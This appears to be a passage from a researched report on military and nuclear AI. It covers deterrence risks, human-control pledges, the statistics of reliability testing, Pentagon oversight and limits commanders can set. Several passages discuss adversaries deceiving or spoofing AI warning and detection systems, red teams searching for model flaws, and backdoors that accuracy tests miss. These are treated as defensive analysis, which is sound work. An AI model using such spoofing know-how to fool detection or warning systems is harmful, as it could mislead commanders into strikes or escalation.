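Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could still retaliate after an attack. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND examined how AI might change that belief by 2040, drawing on three 2017 workshops with experts in AI and nuclear security.

Russia and China rely on mobile missile launchers because the launchers are hard to find. AI that combined satellite pictures with other data might find them. Destroying them would still be difficult, because a launcher can move while a missile is in flight. RAND calculated that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads with a flight time of ten minutes to be confident of destroying one launcher. From very close range, one or two cruise missiles might be enough.

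An AI built to find missile launchers can be dangerous even if it works poorly. A country that fears the AI can find its launchers may feel pressure in a crisis to fire its missiles before it loses them. If the country is confident that decoys or disguises can deceive the AI, it can wait. Spoofing makes war less likely in this case because it protects the country's ability to retaliate.

An adversary could start a war because he believes, even wrongly, that he can spoof an AI system that warns of attack. Geist and Lohn describe an adversary who thinks he has found a pattern of launches that the system will classify as harmless while the missiles are on their way. He might then believe he could strike first and escape retaliation.

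He would have to be very confident, though. If *q* is his estimate of the chance that the deception works, *G* what he gains if it does and *L* what he loses if it doesn't, attacking is worthwhile only if:

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

If retaliation would be 1,000 times as bad for him as success would be good, *q* has to be above 99.9 per cent. Few attacks on AI are that reliable, especially against a secret system he can't practise on. But the calculation assumes he is safe if he does nothing. A leader who expects the enemy to attack soon anyway might accept much worse odds.

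On the other hand, doubt may make leaders more careful. Geist and Lohn note that a state confident that it can predict escalation may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Doubt about a warning system can also encourage caution. In the earlier crisis example, the alarm was 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times, so when it sounded, the chance that the attack was real was 50 per cent. If the officer learns that faults and deception make the alarm only 100 times as likely, the chance falls to about 9 per cent, and he has more reason to wait for other evidence.

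A leader who doubts a warning of attack can wait only if he thinks his country could still retaliate after being hit. A country with missiles on submarines at sea can usually wait. A country that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes may respond to doubt by preparing to launch sooner. Soviet leaders had this fear late in the Cold War and, according to Geist and Lohn, considered a system that would launch missiles automatically if it lost contact with them. They apparently settled instead on Perimetr, which would pass the authority to launch to field commanders.

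The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, before people understood its limits. Some hoped that AI advice might eventually be less prone to error than human advice. These expert opinions predate today's chatbots, so they are more useful for identifying dangers than for estimating their likelihood.

### What nuclear powers have promised

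In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement was a political understanding, not a treaty, and included no inspections. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea took part in neither statement.

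The United States and China have since gone further in some ways. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could interrupt the exchange between A and B if someone at A called to ask about the boats before putting the missiles on alert.

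Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the 2024 understanding because it covers conventional war, but it is also vaguer, and Bessent's reported remarks don't mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi only as saying that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

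### What the promises leave out

A president could keep the 2024 promise and still start a nuclear war because of an AI error. If software reported an attack that wasn't happening, an AI adviser recommended retaliation and the president gave the order, a human would have made the decision. A human would also have made the decision in 1983 if Petrov had passed on the warning and Soviet leaders had launched. Lohn and Geist (2018) warn in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon.

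The 2022 statement comes closer to covering warning and advice, because it includes actions that inform a decision. But it doesn't specify what the human has to do, so an officer who forwards an AI assessment without seeing the sensor data might meet the requirement.

Parts of the American nuclear establishment already use AI. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* reports that a 2025 US budget law set aside $115 million to speed up nuclear security work with AI, and that Anthropic said Claude was in use at national nuclear laboratories. Neither fact shows that AI has a role in warning or launch decisions, but a promise that covers only the final decision to launch would not rule out using AI for warning.

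The promises also barely cover conventional war, where AI is much more common. The Shenzhen agreement would apply to a major attack, but perhaps not to a boarding party or a missile battery going on alert, and either could start the kind of exchange described earlier. A human "involved" in an operation might have only seconds to approve it.

Outsiders have no reliable way to check any of this, because a satellite can't show whether an officer read the evidence before he approved a launch. Most participants in the RAND workshops doubted that arms control for AI itself was feasible. Geist and Lohn suggest limiting where missiles are based, which is easier to see. Countries could agree not to base the missiles needed for a surprise attack within a certain distance of each other's mobile launchers. Even if AI then found a launcher, the attacker would have no weapon close enough to hit it before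 it moved, and the launcher's owner would have less reason to fire first.

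## What testing and rules govern reliance on these systems?

Even under promises to keep humans in control, each armed force decides how much evidence it requires before its commanders may act on what a system reports. In peacetime, most of that evidence comes from tests. A good test result supports a narrower claim than people often assume, and it provides little evidence of how the system will perform against an enemy.

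### What a clean record proves

Suppose a detector completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually look for the value of *p* that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. Testing stronger claims soon becomes too expensive if each trial needs an aircraft and a target. The last column of the table below assumes ten trials a day.

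| Failure rate is below | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 8 years |
| One in a million | 3,000,000 | 822 years |

A single failure along the way raises the number of trials needed to support 0.1 per cent from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

The trials must also be independent. Video frames from one flight share the same weather, ground and camera angle, so 3,000 frames are not 3,000 trials. If testers take *m* frames from each flight, and results within a flight have a correlation of ρ, the frames are worth roughly this many independent trials:

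*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

With 100 frames from each of 30 flights and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between frames from the same flight, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent trials. They support a failure rate of 5 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. Test conditions must also match those of war. The Air Force targeting program could have kept a good record for years if testers had shown it only oblique views.

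Even a perfect set of trials can miss rare flaws. If a flaw affects one input in a million, 3,000 random trials will miss it 99.7 per cent of the time. A flaw that rare hardly matters as a source of accidents. But the 3/*n* rule holds only if the inputs in use arrive at random, as they did in the test, and an adversary who finds the flaw can present the input that triggers it at will.

### Searching for failures

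Adversarial testing searches for failures instead of sampling inputs at random. A red team studies the model, its sensors and its users, looks for any input that makes the system fail, and records how much skill, time and equipment the search took. This kind of search exposed a weakness in the Go program KataGo.

If a red team's attack on a system succeeds, it proves that the system has a flaw. A failure to find one is harder to interpret, because the team may have had two weeks to look and an enemy may have two years. A force can learn more from such a failure by giving its red team information an enemy is unlikely to have, such as the model's weights and confidence scores. If skilled people fail even with those advantages, an outsider will probably struggle too.

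Two teams can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15 without seeing the first team's list, and five appear on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the flaws the first team found. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 60. The teams have found 30 different ones between them, so about 30 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

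Commanders need results from both red teams and random trials, because a red team's list of 30 flaws doesn't show how often a system fails in ordinary use. The Pentagon has little experience of adversarial testing in the field, so DARPA set up its SABER exercises.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. If a detector fails on three of 3,000 test pictures and engineers retrain it on those three, a perfect score on the same test mainly shows that it has learned those three pictures. The engineers need new pictures to find out whether it has improved.

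Reusing a test to choose between versions of a system also makes the chosen version look more accurate than it is. If 20 versions of a detector all have a true error rate of 2 per cent but make their mistakes on different pictures, the best of them will typically have an error rate of about 1.2 per cent on a test of 1,000 pictures, by chance alone. The engineers pick that version and report 1.2 per cent, but in use it gets 2 per cent wrong like the others.

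Instead of repeating all the tests, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and have people examine only the cases where the answers differ. If the versions agree on all 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, they probably differ on fewer than 0.1 per cent of such inputs, and most of the old evidence still applies. Retraining from scratch can change much more. Two of the identically trained classifiers described earlier disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs, which would leave 480 of the 3,000 cases to examine. Like ordinary accuracy tests, the comparison would also miss a backdoor.

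### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Pentagon policy already contains sound rules on testing, but they apply to weapons. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous functions, including those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, describes the January 2023 version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update. The updated directive requires realistic tests against adaptive adversaries who use feasible countermeasures, and further tests after software changes to make sure that safety features still work.

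The directive sets out when a weapon needs an extra review by senior officials before development, but it prohibits no particular type of weapon, according to Lawfare. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed this review. The deputy secretary can waive most of it in cases of urgent military need. People often misread the directive as a ban. A former official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons.

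The directive's current status is uncertain. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but there seems to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the new version. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points to the basic difficulty that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

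A better definition would still leave out much of the software commanders now rely on. Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on how much it can do without an operator. A platform that proposes targets for an officer to approve doesn't need this review, and neither does a chatbot that summarises intelligence. The review would not have applied to the chatbot in the Chinese ship incident or to the use of Maven before the strike on the school in Minab.

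The boundary between human and AI control may also be moving. Bloomberg obtained an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV's version of the story, reports that the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and perhaps fully autonomous ones later. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

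### Who does the testing?

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it wanted a judgement on new weapons from someone other than the people buying them. The office approves test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress, while the armed services carry out most of the tests. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He described much of its work as redundant and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

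The services can still test their own systems, but the cut leaves fewer people to object when a service plans test flights only in good weather. A Senate bill would go further and give a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That would bring testers and users together, which speeds up repairs, but the organisation that wants a system to succeed would also judge it.

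In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release.

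Testers would need to run 100 independent trials a day to complete 3,000 in 30 days. That isn't feasible for a detector that has to fly, but it is for a chatbot, because testers can automate the questioning. People would still have to write good questions and judge many of the answers.

The strategy's metrics may matter as much as the deadline. It requires measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and bases future funding mainly on usage and effect. The closest it comes to measuring accuracy is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which is aimed at ideological bias. These incentives give programme managers little reason to spend a month looking for errors.

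The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon supervises its AI in a report of 14 October 2026. The report, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February. The Pentagon's 2022 plan set 64 tasks for using AI responsibly. It made a central AI office responsible for guidance, while military departments and agencies carried out much of the work. GAO concluded that the central office lacked the staff and coordination to support that work properly. The office had also moved down a level in August 2025, and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary.

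The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of 64 tasks were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where parts of the Pentagon share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. GAO recommended that the office address the staff shortage and give the council a charter. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

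GAO also surveyed officials in charge of ten AI projects, including target recognition and surveillance. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which is a good sign because it shows they had looked. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's own principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to support a percentage for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also only a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that people in the department understood them to be important but that they were not an instruction.

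### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain has made its policy more binding on its own staff. A directive of November 2024, JSP 936, sets requirements for AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including systems that are not weapons, and makes named senior officers answerable for following them. American officers have no equally clear rule on who is responsible for a chatbot's reliability. In October 2025, the named British officers published a progress report, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork*. No public evidence shows whether British systems fail less often as a result of the directive, and the ministry still supervises itself.

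NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for military AI, which cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. The reliability principle is that each system should have a well-defined use and that members should test it for that use throughout its life. Another principle is that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are not law, and NATO relies largely on its members to do the testing. In 2025 the alliance bought its own version of Maven, so a flaw in that software could affect the headquarters of many countries at once.

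United Nations talks cover autonomous weapons but not most decision-support software. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on these weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A separate group of experts meets in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons. Its mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

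By the time Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed the American directive, dozens of states had expressed interest in a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. Such a treaty could prevent some of the worst malfunctions, but it would do little about an officer who approves a false target in good faith.

### Field early, or prove it first?

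Supporters of speed argue that delay also kills people. The War on the Rocks article cites Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots, and AI aboard the drone can finish the flight. A force that had waited for 30,000 failure-free trials before using this AI would have lost those drones. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, believes the department has used too little AI in the past.

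Defence against drones is probably the best case for fielding a system before it is fully tested. Suppose drones damage a base once a month, and a new system would stop half of these attacks. During six more months of testing, the base would suffer three attacks that the system could have stopped. If the untested system has a 2 per cent chance each month of shooting down a friendly aircraft, the chance over six months is about 11 per cent. A commander could reasonably accept that risk, especially if he can keep friendly aircraft away from the base.

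In a memo of 28 September 2026, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. If early tests suggest that the danger is low or manageable, officials are to grant temporary approval while the paperwork continues. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. That limit makes sense for a gun mount, but for a learned model much depends on whether officials treat retraining as a material change. They should do so until a comparison of the old and new versions shows that little has changed.

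People who want these systems proven before they are used argue that a software fault, unlike a faulty rifle, affects every unit on the same day. They add that users may not discover the fault until it has caused harm. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says safety and military usefulness don't compete. He told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as "operationally effective AI". Testing helps troops learn what a system can't do, which they need to know to fight with it.

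Complete proof is out of reach, as the 822 years in the table show, so demanding it would amount to a ban. Much of the dispute depends on whether people find out when a system fails. When a crew fires an interceptor, it knows within seconds whether it hit the drone. A Ukrainian unit can watch its drone's video and send the manufacturer a complaint the same evening. But when a chatbot leaves a bridge out of a summary, or a detector misses a painted truck, nobody finds out unless someone checks. Early fielding is therefore easier to justify for counter-drone weapons than for intelligence software, although the Pentagon has made chatbots available to millions of people.

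The case for learning in use also depends on the force collecting the lessons. It may not do so, given that the three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had already recommended in April that federal agencies collect and apply lessons from buying AI.

The direction of U.S. policy is unclear. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach in the president's June memorandum and another order that month. But the memorandum also directs agencies to adopt AI faster and leaves accountability to the military chain of command instead of outside regulators (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). Commanders will therefore have to set many of the limits themselves.

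### Limits a command can set

A force can field a system before its reliability is certain if it limits what depends on the system's output. In the CSET study *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) advise commanders to consider a decision-support system's scope, its data and how people work with it. They see real advantages in such systems and want forces to define where each one may be used and to train its users.

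A useful definition of scope is specific enough for software to enforce. "Finding trucks by day, in open country, from between 500 and 2,000 metres" sets conditions that a drone can check with its clock, map and altimeter, while "finding vehicles" is too broad. Outside those conditions, the screen could mark every detection as untested. Limiting the scope also makes testing more practical, because 3,000 trials under one set of conditions support a much stronger claim than the same number spread over ten. The command can widen the scope once it has tested the system in new conditions.

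A new system can also start by running in the background, analysing the same material as staff while they work as before. Nobody acts on its answers until someone has compared them with the staff's. This tests the system in real conditions at little risk, but it saves no time during the trial, and the comparison will miss any mistake that the staff and the system both make.

Independent confirmation limits the harm from errors that testing has missed. In the earlier example with decoys, a system produced 95 correct alerts and 1,030 wrong ones, so only 8 per cent were right. Suppose the command acts only if a second sensor agrees, and that sensor confirms 90 per cent of the real launchers and 5 per cent of the false alerts. This leaves about 86 correct alerts and 52 wrong ones, so 62 per cent are right. A third source of the same quality would raise this to 97 per cent. These figures hold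 only if the sources are independent. For a listed building such as the school in Minab, confirmation would mean looking at a recent picture of it rather than finding the same entry in another system.

Requiring more sources also means missing some real launchers. With two confirmations, the command would act on only 77 of the 95 that the system found. It could reserve the stricter rule for strikes that might kill civilians or widen a war, and accept a single source when deciding where to send a drone for another look.

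Commands also need a rule for when to stop using a system, written before a war, when nobody is in a hurry. A command that accepts one wrong label in 1,000 could check 500 randomly chosen outputs a week against other evidence. The sample should include frames in which the system reported nothing. If the system errs at the accepted rate, the command should expect one error about every two weeks, and three or more in a single week only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Three or more errors in a week would be a good reason to suspend the system until engineers have investigated. This rule would cause a needless suspension about once every 16 months.

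A command can follow such a rule only if it can work without the system. Staff who have planned every strike in Maven for two years may not remember how to do it with maps, telephones and separate databases, and new arrivals may never have learned. The command can test this in an exercise by switching off the software without notice and counting how many targets the staff can prepare properly in a day. If they manage 300 with the system and 40 without it, the commander knows that suspending it would mean 260 fewer targets a day. A commander who has no such count will be tempted to leave a suspect system running because he doesn't know how well his staff would manage without it.
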